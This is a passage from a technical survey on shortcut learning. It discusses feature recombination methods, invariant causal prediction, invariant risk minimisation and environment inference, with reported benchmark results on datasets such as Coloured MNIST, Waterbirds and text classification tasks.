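After 10,000 training steps, the method starts shuffling the bias vectors within each batch. The main classifier must then predict the label of the image that supplied the causal vector, and the bias classifier the label of the image that supplied the bias vector. CAL instead trains the shortcut part not to predict the label, which is an odd requirement because a shortcut does predict the label in the training data.

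Recombination also adds variety that repeating rare examples cannot. Lee, Kim and colleagues showed the value of variety using handwritten digits whose colour usually matched the label. When they repeated the 1% of training images that broke this pattern until these images filled half of every batch, accuracy on test images with unrelated colours was 67.2%. Accuracy rose to 78.0% when the training set had five times as many distinct pattern-breaking images, even though these filled only 1% of each batch.

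The next table compares ordinary training, an earlier method that only gives more weight to hard examples, and swapping. In the face dataset, the task was to tell young faces from old ones, and the shortcut was gender. Its test set contained only faces that contradicted the shortcut.

| Dataset | Training images that break the pattern | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
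| Coloured digits | 1% | 52.1% | 61.9% | 81.7% |
| Objects in corrupted images | 1% | 25.8% | 33.1% | 36.5% |
| Faces | 0.5% | 56.9% | 62.2% | 63.9% |

The gain over reweighting was large only for the digits, where colour and shape are easy to separate. On the digits, the two encoders reached 74.0% without swapping, 72.3% with swapping from the start and 81.7% with delayed swapping. Early in training, the vectors still mix colour and shape, so swapping them mostly adds noise.

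Lee, Kim and colleagues also swapped the bias vectors at test time, which lowered accuracy on the digits from 76.1% to 71.4%. The classifier therefore still depended slightly on the bias vector. This test cannot detect colour information in the causal vector, because swapping the bias vectors leaves the causal vector unchanged. A better test would be to train a small classifier to predict the colour from the causal vector and measure its accuracy separately for each digit.

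### Molecule pairs and video clips

*Shift-Robust Molecular Relational Learning with Causal Substructure* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2023) adapted the three losses of CAL to pairs of molecules, such as a drug and a solvent. The part of a molecule that matters can depend on its partner. For example, one fluorine-containing group strongly affects how well a molecule dissolves in water but may not matter in oil. The paper's method, CMRL, therefore uses shortcut vectors from other molecules, computed as if each were paired with the same partner. This replaces P(s) with P(s | partner).

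Recombination without this condition did much worse than no recombination, while removing recombination altogether made little difference. CMRL also had only a small advantage when predicting interactions between drugs with new core structures. Its AUROC on one dataset was 82.1%, compared with 80.2% for CIGIN, the network it builds on, and both scored 83.8% on another. Both models scored above 98% when the test drugs also appeared in the training data, so CMRL closed little of the gap.

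*Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) predicts the sentiment of video clips from words, voice and facial expression. In its training data, the word "also" happened to appear mostly in positive clips. *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (2023) had earlier swapped latent vectors for the same task, separately for each type of input. Jiang and colleagues connect the three types in one graph and then apply the same losses as CAL.

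On a test set with different links between words and sentiment, their method, MMCI, was 83.3% accurate at telling positive from negative clips, compared with 81.3% for a strong conventional model. On the ordinary test set, its advantage was 1.1 points. Removing recombination reduced accuracy on the ordinary set from 89.3% to 86.9%. Adding each causal vector to its own shortcut vector instead of a random one gave 87.9%, so random partners account for 1.4 of the 2.4 points lost. Each batch contained only eight clips, so a causal vector had few possible partners at each step.

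### Recombining the input itself

Researchers who recombine the images themselves can look at the results. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) lists several related techniques, including masking the shortcut region, generating new images and mixing existing ones.

Two common mixing methods, MixUp and CutMix, don't distinguish the object from the shortcut. MixUp takes a weighted average of two images and their labels, while CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. If MixUp combines 70% of a cow on grass with 30% of a camel on sand, the label becomes 70% cow and 30% camel, and the landscape becomes 70% grass and 30% sand, so the landscape predicts the mixed label as well as it predicted the original ones.

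*Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) replaces the background instead. One pretrained model finds the labelled object and another traces its outline. An image generator then fills in everything outside the outline according to a prompt such as "lake" or "forest", producing four new versions of every training image. The network first learns to give similar representations to versions of the same image, then learns the labels through GroupDRO, which concentrates training on the group with the highest loss.

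The table shows the worst-group accuracy reported by Yadav and colleagues. DFR retrains only the final layer on balanced data. LISA mixes examples from different domains, and Decompose-and-Compose cuts existing images into parts and recombines them.

| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8% | 61.3% | 74.9% |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.6% | 67.1% | 76.1% |
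| DFR | Validation | 92.3% | 72.8% | 87.3% |
| LISA | Training and validation | 89.2% | 59.8% | 81.9% |
| Decompose-and-Compose | Validation | 92.4% | 78.3% | 84.9% |
| Generated backgrounds | Training and validation | 92.5% | 81.7% | 87.4% |

Generated backgrounds had a clear advantage only on MetaShift. On the other two datasets, DFR did almost as well without generating images. The training procedure also mattered. When Yadav and colleagues skipped the first training stage and treated the generated images as ordinary extra data, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 89.6%, below the 91.6% of GroupDRO on the original images.

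Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, generated new backgrounds and lighting for videos of robots at work. The generator follows the outlines in the original footage, which preserves the robot's movements. A robot-control model trained only on real videos picked up a toy in 11 of 20 trials in familiar surroundings and in none of 20 against a new background. With generated videos added to the training data, it succeeded in 14 trials in familiar surroundings and 17 against the new background. The gain was much larger against the new background, as we would expect if the model trained only on real videos had relied on the familiar background.

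### Why the losses don't identify the causal part

The 90% example shows that recombination fails when a copy of the shortcut leaks into the causal vector, and CAL's total loss can even be lower with the leak. Suppose the true cause agrees with the label in 80% of examples, and its errors are independent of the shortcut's. If the causal vector contains only the cause, the lowest possible average of −log p(y | c) is 0.50. If it also contains the shortcut, the average falls to 0.25. L_unif can be zero either way, because the shortcut classifier can give every class the same probability whatever its input. With λ₂ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.75 for the correct split and 0.38 for the leaked one.

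If the cause completely determines the label, as the shapes did in the synthetic graphs, both splits can reach zero loss. The result then depends on which features are easier to learn and on the network's design. *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information* (2025) shows that the part a network selects may differ from the true causal part, whether the cause is fully or partially informative about the label.

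The causal part of a graph cannot share more information with the label than the whole graph does, though it may be easier to learn from. Sui and colleagues claim otherwise when they argue that the causal part will not grow to include the whole graph. A related method, DIR, looks for a part of the graph that gives stable predictions under many recombinations. *Learning Causally Invariant Representations for Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs* (2022) criticizes DIR's theory for relying on the component that selects this part, because that component can itself learn the shortcut. In the paper's experiments, DIR was unstable and sensitive to spurious correlations.

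Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a more general result about separating the factors behind unlabelled data. Suppose two independent standard normal factors, z₁ and z₂, determine every image. The mixtures (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and standard normal, and a model built on them can generate exactly the same images, so it is impossible to tell from the images alone which pair is the real one. The theorem covers any set of independent factors whose joint distribution has a density. Infinitely many alternative sets, in which every new factor depends on every original one, always fit the data equally well. Separating the factors therefore requires assumptions about both the model and the data.

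Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven datasets. The random seed and the settings affected how well the models separated the factors more than the choice of method did, and there seemed to be no way to identify the good models without labels for the factors.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to recombination, because recombination uses class labels and deals with correlated factors. But class labels alone aren't enough to separate two features that both predict the class.

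### Shortcuts that are hard to learn or never fail

The method of Lee, Kim and colleagues assumes that the network learns the shortcut first, which is plausible for colour but less so for a faint scanner mark. If an obvious sign of disease is easier to learn than the mark, the bias encoder will learn the sign instead. The method would then shuffle the sign among patients and concentrate on those whose scans don't match their diagnosis, for whom the mark may be the best remaining clue. This could make the network rely more on the shortcut.

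If the shortcut agrees with the label in every training example, the choice of which features to keep with the label and which to shuffle is arbitrary. Suppose all cows stand on grass and all camels on sand. A classifier could predict the labels equally well from the animal or the landscape, so the training data give no reason to shuffle the landscapes rather than the animals.

Even data with counterexamples to the shortcut may not show which feature is causal. In an example from *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), the causal part of a graph disagrees with the label in 20% of cases in each of two environments, while the shortcut disagrees in 10% of cases in one and 30% in the other. When equal amounts of data from each are pooled without environment labels, both features disagree with the label in 20% of cases. A second pooled dataset with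 the roles of the two features reversed would look identical, so any algorithm that identifies the causal feature in one dataset would choose the shortcut in the other, even if it tries to infer the missing environment labels.

### Wrong labels and impossible examples

Recombination assumes that the causal part of an example determines the label, whatever that part is joined to. This assumption fails when the label depends on the combination. A flat voice can make "great job" sarcastic, so joining a sincere clip's words to another clip's voice may reverse the sentiment while the training label stays positive. In the extreme case, the label depends only on whether two binary features match. If each feature is a fair coin flip, shuffling one of them across examples makes the label random with respect to the new pair. The poor results of unconditioned recombination in CMRL may reflect a milder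 version of this problem.

Recombined vectors may also correspond to no possible molecule or clip. Giving too much weight to recombined examples reduced accuracy in all three methods based on these losses. CAL's accuracy fell when λ₂ rose above 0.5, and CMRL and MMCI did badly when the corresponding weight was 1. Lee, Yoon and colleagues attribute this to noise from the added shortcuts, while Jiang and colleagues attribute it to interference with the way their network combines words, voice and expression.

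Artefacts in generated images can also become new shortcuts, as Tong and colleagues warn. If someone generates only cows on sand to fill a rare group, any visible trace of the generator will indicate a cow. Yadav and colleagues largely avoid this by generating new backgrounds for every training image.

### Supplying the missing information

Recombining features requires information beyond the class labels to identify which part of an example is the shortcut. An outline of the object is often enough when the shortcut is the background, but it doesn't help when the shortcut is gender in a face or tone in a review.

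An analyst can also label the shortcut in some examples, measure how well the causal vector predicts the shortcut among examples of the same class, and choose the model whose causal vector predicts it least well. Decompose-and-Compose uses group labels only for validation, so it needs far fewer of them than labelling the whole training set would require.

Environment labels can also help. *Joint Learning of Label and Environment Causal Independence for Graph Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) requires the causal part to be independent of the environment and the shortcut part to be independent of the label. A copied hospital token would violate the first condition, because tokens differ between hospitals. The second condition is harder to justify for a confounded shortcut, which correlates with the label in the training data.

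Tong and colleagues propose checking the fidelity of generated data before training. They pass the combined real and generated videos through a pretrained network and find the direction in which the resulting vectors vary most. They divide the absolute mean along this direction by the standard deviation. A sharp drop in this ratio is meant to indicate that the generated videos no longer fit with the real ones. The table compares this ratio with a robustness score, which combines a control model's errors in familiar and new scenes and is zero by definition for real data alone.

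| Real to generated videos | Ratio of mean to standard deviation | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 1:0 | 0.142 | 0 |
| 1:1 | 0.217 | 56.4 |
| 1:2 | 0.164 | 60.3 |
| 1:3 | 0.010 | 36.6 |
| 1:4 | 0.059 | 53.9 |
| 1:5 | 0.145 | 41.5 |

The check selected the 1:1 mixture, which was close to the best, and it detected the collapse at 1:3. But at 1:4 the robustness score recovered while the check's ratio was still low, and at 1:5 the score was poor although the ratio was back to its value for real data. The trials with physical robots compared the selected mixture only with real data, so they support adding generated videos but don't test the check. The check also does not use the robot's actions, so it cannot show whether an action still correlates with a particular background.

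## Training one predictor to be optimal in every environment

Feature recombination works only if the analyst can tell which part of an example is the shortcut. Data from several environments can help identify it, because a shortcut's strength often differs between environments. Statisticians first used this difference to search for causes among a short list of variables. Machine learning researchers later used it to define a training objective for neural networks.

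### Testing every set of variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, considered a target Y and a list of measured variables, some of which cause Y. They assume that the environments may differ in any way that does not act on Y directly. Y then responds to its direct causes in the same way everywhere, with the same distribution of noise. Their method, *invariant causal prediction*, looks for sets of variables with this property:

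1. For every subset of the variables, fit a regression of Y on that subset.
2. Discard the subset if the regression's errors have a different mean or variance in different environments.
3. Report only the variables that appear in every remaining subset.

Suppose X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, each effect equals its cause plus independent noise with variance 1, and X₁ has variance 1 in one environment and 2 in the other. The empty subset fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 3. X₂ alone fails because its best weight for predicting Y is 2/3 in one environment and 3/4 in the other. X₁ alone passes, and so do X₁ and X₂ together, since their best weights are one half each in both environments. X₁, the true cause of Y, is the only variable in both subsets that pass.

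If each test wrongly rejects a valid subset at most 5% of the time, the method identifies a variable that is not a cause at most 5% of the time. The set of true causes usually passes its test, and when it does, any variable common to all the passing subsets is a true cause. The method can be used without knowing what differed between the environments, but it often identifies no causes. With a single environment, the empty subset passes, so the method returns nothing. The same happens if only the noise in X₂ changes, because Y then has the same distribution in both environments.

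Searching over subsets of variables is also impractical for images and text, because twenty variables already have about a million subsets and a single pixel does not cause anything the classifier should predict.

### From variables to representations

Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the search over subsets with a search over representations. Invariant risk minimisation looks for a representation Φ on which a single final layer w is the best possible in every environment, and chooses the one with the lowest total loss:

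minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ)

subject to: w minimises Rᵉ(w̄ ∘ Φ) over all final layers w̄, for every environment e

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e. For squared error and cross-entropy, the best final layer, if it can take any form, outputs the average label for each value of the representation. The constraint therefore requires examples with the same representation to have the same average label in every environment. A representation of pasture violates this constraint if animals on pasture are more often cows in one country than in another.

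This condition allows the amount of noise in Y to vary between environments, which invariant causal prediction does not. In the numerical example by Arjovsky and colleagues, where the noise in Y had variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, invariant causal prediction would discard every subset of variables, including the correct one.

IRM is less cautious in another respect, because it uses the most accurate invariant predictor instead of only the variables that all invariant predictors share. In the example with four subsets, it would keep both X₁ and X₂. That predictor is invariant across the two training environments but fails if the way Y produces X₂ changes. The training environments must therefore differ in how the shortcut relates to the label, not just in the inputs.

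### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Enforcing the constraint exactly would require refitting the final layer in every environment after each change to the representation. Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the constraint with a penalty called IRMv1, which they derived in four steps.

1. **Penalise violations.** Add a term λ · D(w, Φ, e) to the loss for each environment, where D measures how far w is from the best final layer in environment e.
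2. **Measure the gradient, not the distance.** An obvious choice for D is the squared distance between w and the best final layer, but this jumps at the solution. In their numerical example, let the representation be (X₁, cX₂) and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction uses only X₁. The correct value of c is 0. At c = 0.01, the best final layer in the first environment compensates for the small c with a weight of about 91 on the second number, so the squared distance exceeds 8,000. At c = 0 it is zero. The squared gradient of the loss with respect to w is also zero when w is optimal, but it changes smoothly. For a loss of half the squared error, it is 100c² in the first environment and 400c² in the second.
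3. **Fix the final layer.** Making the representation smaller and the final layer larger by the same factor leaves every prediction unchanged but shrinks the gradient towards zero. To prevent this, IRMv1 holds w constant and trains only Φ.
4. **Use a single number.** Any linear invariant predictor can be rewritten so that Φ outputs the prediction itself and the final layer multiplies it by 1.

The result is

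minimise over Φ: Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² at w = 1 ]

Here Φ is the whole network, and w is a fixed multiplier used only to define the penalty. The penalty is positive if scaling all the network's scores slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, which means the scores are too small or too large there.

Squaring the gradient from one small batch would overestimate the penalty, because the square of random noise is positive. Arjovsky and colleagues instead multiply the gradients of two separate batches from the same environment.

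The weight λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and invariance. With λ = 0, the objective is the sum of the environments' losses, which is ordinary ERM when the environments are the same size. A larger λ enforces the constraint more strictly, but a network that outputs zero for every input has no penalty, so the loss term is still needed to make the predictions useful. A zero gradient is a weaker condition than full invariance, and Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) give a case in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* where this makes IRMv1 do worse than ERM.

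### Coloured MNIST

The standard test of IRM uses the MNIST handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. They coloured each image red or green so that the colour disagreed with the final label in 20% of images in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. A classifier can therefore reach 75% accuracy using shape, or 80% to 90% in training using colour.

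| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1's accuracy came within about six percentage points of that of a network given images without colour. The IRMv1 network was still not fully invariant. Images with the same score had somewhat different average labels in different environments, especially at extreme scores, where there were few training images.

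Minimising the loss in the worst training environment would not have solved this problem. Even in the training environment where colour is least reliable, it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time, which is more often than shape does. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under standard conditions, this kind of training amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments.

### The same problem with two bits

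Kamath and colleagues reduced Coloured MNIST to two binary features, so every prediction can be calculated. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. X₁ stands for the shape and disagrees with Y 25% of the time in every environment. X₂ stands for the colour and disagrees with Y 10% and 20% of the time in the two training environments and 90% in the test environment. The loss is half the squared error.

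ERM trains on the pooled data, where X₂ disagrees with Y 15% of the time. When both features are +1, the probability that Y = +1 is (0.75 × 0.85)/(0.75 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15), or 0.944, so the best prediction is 2 × 0.944 − 1 = 0.889. The other predictions follow in the same way.

| | ERM, X₂ = +1 | ERM, X₂ = −1 | IRM, either value of X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ = +1 | 0.889 | −0.308 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = −1 | 0.308 | −0.889 | −0.5 |

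ERM's prediction always has the same sign as X₂. IRM cannot use X₂, because the average of Y when X₂ = +1 is 0.8 in one training environment and 0.6 in the other. It can use X₁, because the average of Y when X₁ = +1 is 0.5 in both. In the test environment, ERM gets the sign wrong 90% of the time and its loss is 0.985, almost twice the 0.5 from always predicting zero. IRM's loss is 0.375, the same as in training.

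λ has to be large in this example because the penalty on ERM's predictor is small. The gradient for that predictor is about −0.042 in one training environment and +0.042 in the other, so the squared gradients add up to only 0.0036. ERM's total training loss is 0.436 and the invariant predictor's is 0.75, so ERM's predictor has the lower IRMv1 objective unless λ exceeds about 87. If X₂ disagreed with Y 12.5% and 17.5% of the time instead, the gradients would be half as large, the penalty a quarter as large, and λ would have to exceed about 350.

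### Three kinds of shortcut in text

Grunenwald and colleagues tested IRMv1 on shortcuts that arise from the label, from a confounder and from selection. They passed each text through DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, and trained only a final linear layer on the resulting 768 numbers. ERM and IRMv1 therefore had the same representation and trainable weights, and differed only in their objective.

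The three tasks were to predict whether readers found an Amazon book review helpful, which of four topics an article in the AG News dataset covered, and whether an IMDB film description was for a thriller or a romance. Grunenwald and colleagues treat the first two tasks as causal and the third as anti-causal. Each dataset contained between 87,000 and 128,000 texts with balanced classes.

For a shortcut caused by the label, they inserted an unrelated word, such as "moon" or "sun", before common words such as "the". The inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. For a confounded shortcut, a hidden variable influenced the label in the same way everywhere. The inserted word matched this variable with a 1% or 10% error rate in training and never matched it in the test. For a shortcut caused by selection, they chose which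 texts to include instead of inserting words. In the film data, 70% or 90% of the training examples were long romances or short thrillers, and the test set contained only short romances and long thrillers.

| Origin of shortcut | Dataset | ERM, data like training | IRM, data like training | ERM, shortcut reversed | IRM, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Amazon | 81.4% | 75.8% | 11.7% | 67.2% |
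| Label | AG News | 81.0% | 76.9% | 41.7% | 79.8% |
| Label | IMDB | 81.2% | 79.0% | 14.7% | 72.8% |
| Confounder | Amazon | 86.9% | 83.3% | 50.1% | 63.8% |
| Confounder | AG News | 86.2% | 74.5% | 24.4% | 69.9% |
| Confounder | IMDB | 74.0% | 71.8% | 62.2% | 69.1% |
| Selection | Amazon | 84.3% | 78.8% | 54.4% | 72.1% |
| Selection | AG News | 92.6% | 88.1% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| Selection | IMDB | 79.4% | 71.6% | 20.9% | 70.1% |

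IRM improved out-of-distribution accuracy in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 points, and reduced accuracy on data like the training data by 2.2 to 11.7 points.

When the shortcut was equally strong in both environments, IRM could not distinguish it from a stable feature and behaved like ERM. A small difference in strength was often enough to help, and accuracy tended to rise as the difference grew. More label noise made ERM rely more on the shortcut but had little effect on IRM.

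The evidence is weakest for confounded shortcuts. Grunenwald and colleagues chose λ = 100 by comparing out-of-distribution accuracies for four values of λ, which someone facing an unknown shift would not have. In this comparison, ERM beat every version of IRM on the confounded shortcut, for all three datasets and all four levels of label noise. On AG News with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% and IRM with λ = 100 scored 77.0%. The paper's text nevertheless describes IRM as consistently better. These accuracies are averages over two shortcut strengths, which may partly explain why they differ from the main results.

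### Gender and actors' names

Grunenwald and colleagues also studied an existing correlation between gender and profession in Bias in Bios, a set of about 397,000 short biographies. Each task paired a profession that was mostly male in the dataset with one that was mostly female. The person's gender matched the profession's majority in 99% of examples in one training environment, 80% in the other and none in the test environment. They flipped 25% of the training labels because the text otherwise identified the profession too easily for gender to matter.

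Across ten pairs of professions, average test accuracy rose from 43.35% with ERM to 78.78% with IRM. The gain was larger for similar professions, where the text offered fewer ways to tell them apart. Accuracy rose from 28.3% to 72.3% for the five most similar pairs, and from 58.4% to 85.3% for the five least similar. Models trained with IRM still relied on gender to some extent. Their accuracy at telling attorneys from paralegals was 47.1%, up from 8.4% with ERM but still slightly worse than guessing.

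The model's reliance on actors' names was harder to remove, perhaps because a pretrained model already associates them with other information. In 5% of a set of film reviews, Grunenwald and colleagues replaced an actor's name with Morgan Freeman's or Adam Sandler's. They put Freeman's name in positive reviews and Sandler's in negative ones, always in one training environment and 85% of the time in the other. The table shows test accuracy averaged over original reviews and reviews with helpful or misleading names, and the points of accuracy lost when a misleading name replaced the original.

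| Training | Overall accuracy | Loss on negative reviews | Loss on positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 73.9% | 22.1 | 15.1 |
| IRM, λ = 10 | 74.5% | 17.9 | 11.4 |
| IRM, λ = 50 | 73.2% | 13.4 | 3.1 |
| IRM, λ = 75 | 72.6% | 12.4 | −0.1 |
| IRM, λ = 100 | 70.4% | 14.8 | −5.1 |

No value of λ removed the shortcut for both classes. The average drop in accuracy was smallest at λ = 100, at 4.9 points, but only because opposite effects on the two classes partly cancelled out. The misleading name still lowered accuracy on negative reviews, but now raised it on positive ones. The best λ also depended on how common the names were. When a quarter of the training reviews contained one, λ = 50 gave better overall accuracy than ERM and reduced the average drop from 29.1 to 11.5 points.

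Grunenwald and colleagues note that inserted words are simpler than the shortcuts in natural text, which may involve style or the structure of an argument. They did not fine-tune the language model, and a network with more trainable weights might satisfy the penalty without ignoring the shortcut. IRM's original guarantees mainly concern regression, not classification, and the study did not compare IRM with alternatives such as GroupDRO. Most importantly for practical use, the researchers built every pair of environments around a shortcut they already knew.

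### Choosing environments

Environments can be, for example, hospitals, countries or years of collection. An analyst can also split a single dataset by a recorded variable. Peters and colleagues showed that such a split preserves the relationship between Y and its direct causes as long as Y does not affect the variable, for example because the variable was fixed earlier in time. Splitting pneumonia patients by whether they received antibiotics would violate this condition, because the diagnosis determines the treatment. A random split preserves the relationship but doesn't help, because both halves have the same correlations. Merging small environments gives each one more data but can average away the differences that reveal the shortcut.

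For anti-causal tasks, IRM also requires the same class proportions in every environment. In the example of clinical notes from two hospitals with different disease rates, the symptom word predicted a much higher chance of disease at one hospital than at the other, so IRM would treat it as unstable. Even a representation with no information would violate the constraint, because the average label differs between the hospitals. Balancing sick and healthy patients within each hospital fixes this but also removes the link between the style word and disease, leaving IRM nothing to correct. IRM is more useful when the shortcut still predicts the label within each environment, as pasture does in both countries.

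A confounder can cause a similar problem. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that IRM fails if the confounder's influence on the label changes between environments. In their experiments, that influence was the same in every environment, and only the confounder's link to the inserted word varied. Even if only the frequency of the confounder's values changes, the best prediction from the visible features may change, because those features carry information about the confounder.

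Natural environments may not differ in the strength of the shortcut. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021), in *IRM—when It Works and When It Doesn't*, tested IRM on natural language inference, the task in MNLI. They moved in stages from artificial data with an artificial shortcut to natural data with a natural one. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM brought limited benefits when the environments were MNLI genres, such as fiction or telephone conversations, and did better when the environments were built to differ in the strength of a known shortcut. One plausible reason is that genre affects vocabulary but has little effect on the annotators' habit of using negations in contradictions.

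Once someone has labelled the shortcut, one can build such environments by sampling one set in which the shortcut matches the class label 90% of the time and another in which it matches 70% of the time. This is straightforward, but with the shortcut labels one can also balance the data or apply an independence penalty. Both are simpler than IRM, so IRM is worth the effort only if it works better.

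### Inferring environments from a biased model

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, create environments without labels for either the environment or the shortcut. Their method, EIIL, relies on the tendency of ordinary training to learn shortcuts:

1. Train a reference model with ERM and freeze it.
2. Give each training example a probability of belonging to each of two environments, and adjust these probabilities to make the reference model's IRMv1 penalty as large as possible.
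3. Train a new model on the inferred environments, using IRM or GroupDRO.

If the reference model uses only colour, a split that maximises the violation puts the images whose colour matches the label in one environment and the rest in the other. Colour then predicts the label correctly 100% of the time in one environment and 0% in the other, compared with 90% and 80% in the original environments. This larger difference may be why EIIL did slightly better on Coloured MNIST than IRM did with the original environments. The table also includes CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments and the groups depend on which identities a comment mentions.

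| Dataset and measure | ERM | Inferred environments | Known environments or groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% (IRM) |
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% (GroupDRO) |
| CivilComments, worst-group accuracy | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% (GroupDRO) |

On CivilComments, Creager and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose the settings for every method, so even EIIL needed some group labels.

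How well EIIL works depends on what its reference model learned. On Waterbirds, EIIL worked better when Creager and colleagues stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn the background first. On Coloured MNIST, they varied the share of flipped labels. With more than 20% flipped, colour was the better predictor, the reference model learned it, and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10% flipped, the reference model learned the shape instead. EIIL then built environments in which the relation between shape and label varied, and its test accuracy was poor, although ERM did well. When they supplied a reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level.

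Another, less obvious risk is that the split could put all the positive examples in one environment and all the negative ones in the other. Creager and colleagues show that this maximises the violation just as well. No useful feature is invariant across such a split, because the label is constant within each environment.

### Why the pooled data are not enough

As in the graph example where both features disagreed with the label 20% of the time, pooled data can fit two opposite accounts of which feature is the shortcut, so methods that infer environments have to assume an answer. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that this can happen even when one feature is clearly the better predictor. In the pooled data from the two-bit problem, both features match the label in 63.75% of examples, only X₁ matches in 11.25%, only X₂ matches in 21.25%, and neither matches in 3.75%. At least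 two explanations fit these figures:

- X₁ is stable and disagrees with the label 25% of the time everywhere, while X₂ disagrees 10% of the time in one environment and 20% in the other.
- X₂ is stable and disagrees 15% of the time everywhere, while X₁ disagrees 20% of the time in one environment and 30% in the other.

Lin and colleagues proved that a similar alternative explanation exists for any distribution with shortcuts, so more data of the same kind would not help.

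They confirmed this with a second version of Coloured MNIST, called MCOLOR, in which colour is stable and shape is the shortcut.

| Method | Environment labels | Coloured MNIST, test accuracy | MCOLOR, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Extra weight on hard examples | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Only IRM with environment labels did well on both datasets. EIIL assumes that the easier, more predictive feature is the shortcut, which is why it succeeded on the original dataset and failed on MCOLOR.

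Recombining features to create new environments does not solve the problem and can make it worse, as *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* shows for graphs. Suppose the causal part disagrees with the label 25% of the time and the shortcut 15% of the time on average. If the method misidentifies the shortcut as the causal part, the recombined graphs keep the shortcut with its label and shuffle the real causal part. The causal part then disagrees with the label 50% of the time in the new environment, which increases the shortcut's advantage as a predictor.

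The paper proposes two conditions for learning without environment labels. Under *variation sufficiency*, every shortcut's link with the label must differ between at least two of the underlying environments, while the causal part's link stays the same. Under *variation consistency*, whichever of the causal part and the shortcut predicts the label better in one environment must do so in every environment. This rules out cases where a shortcut is stronger than the causal part in one environment and weaker in another, and the two therefore look equally strong in the pooled data.

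These conditions still don't identify the shortcut. Both explanations of the two-bit data satisfy them, since X₂ is the stronger predictor in every environment either way. The paper's method, GALA, gets the missing information from an assistant model that must be sensitive to the shortcut. It separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, then looks for the part that graphs with the same label share across the two groups. Like EIIL, GALA depends on a suitable biased model.

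### Using side information

Lin and colleagues' own method, ZIN, uses information recorded alongside each example, such as the time or place of collection. A small network assigns examples to environments using only this side information Z. It tries to make the shortcut look as unstable as possible, while the main model tries to find features that remain stable. The penalty measures how much each environment's loss would fall if it had its own final layer:

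Σₖ [ Rₖ(w, Φ) − Rₖ(wₖ, Φ) ]

Here w is the shared final layer and wₖ is the best one for environment k. Lin and colleagues proved that this works under two conditions, for a simplified version that selects features from a list. First, once the stable features are known, Z must give no further information about the label. Second, for each shortcut, some split of the data by Z must change the shortcut's link with the label. If the first condition fails, ZIN may discard a stable feature, and if the second fails, it may keep a shortcut. The first condition rules out using as Z anything the label affects, as Peters and colleagues' rule does, and also any direct cause of the label that is missing from the input.

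In a simulation, a stable feature predicted the label correctly 90% of the time. A shortcut did so 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% of the time in the second. Given only the time of each example, ZIN reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst test environment, compared with 85.5% for IRM given the true split into environments, 57.3% for ERM and 16.8% for EIIL.

More side information helped when it met the conditions. One task was detecting smiles in photographs of celebrities, with gender as the shortcut. When ZIN used one other recorded attribute, such as whether the person looked young, its worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. This rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM reached 75.0%, but its environments were based on gender itself.

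The choice of side information also mattered in a task that classified land cover from satellite data, with Africa as the test region. ZIN scored 66.1% with latitude and longitude and 62.5% with climate measurements, while ERM scored 58.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two ZIN scores to the first condition, because climate helps predict what grows in a place and so carries information about the label that the stable features may not contain.

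## When training for invariance fails

A predictor can satisfy IRM's constraint in every training environment and still rely on shortcuts. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes when this happens in a simple model of classification. Later work showed that IRMv1 can fail even where IRM would succeed.

### More shortcuts than environments

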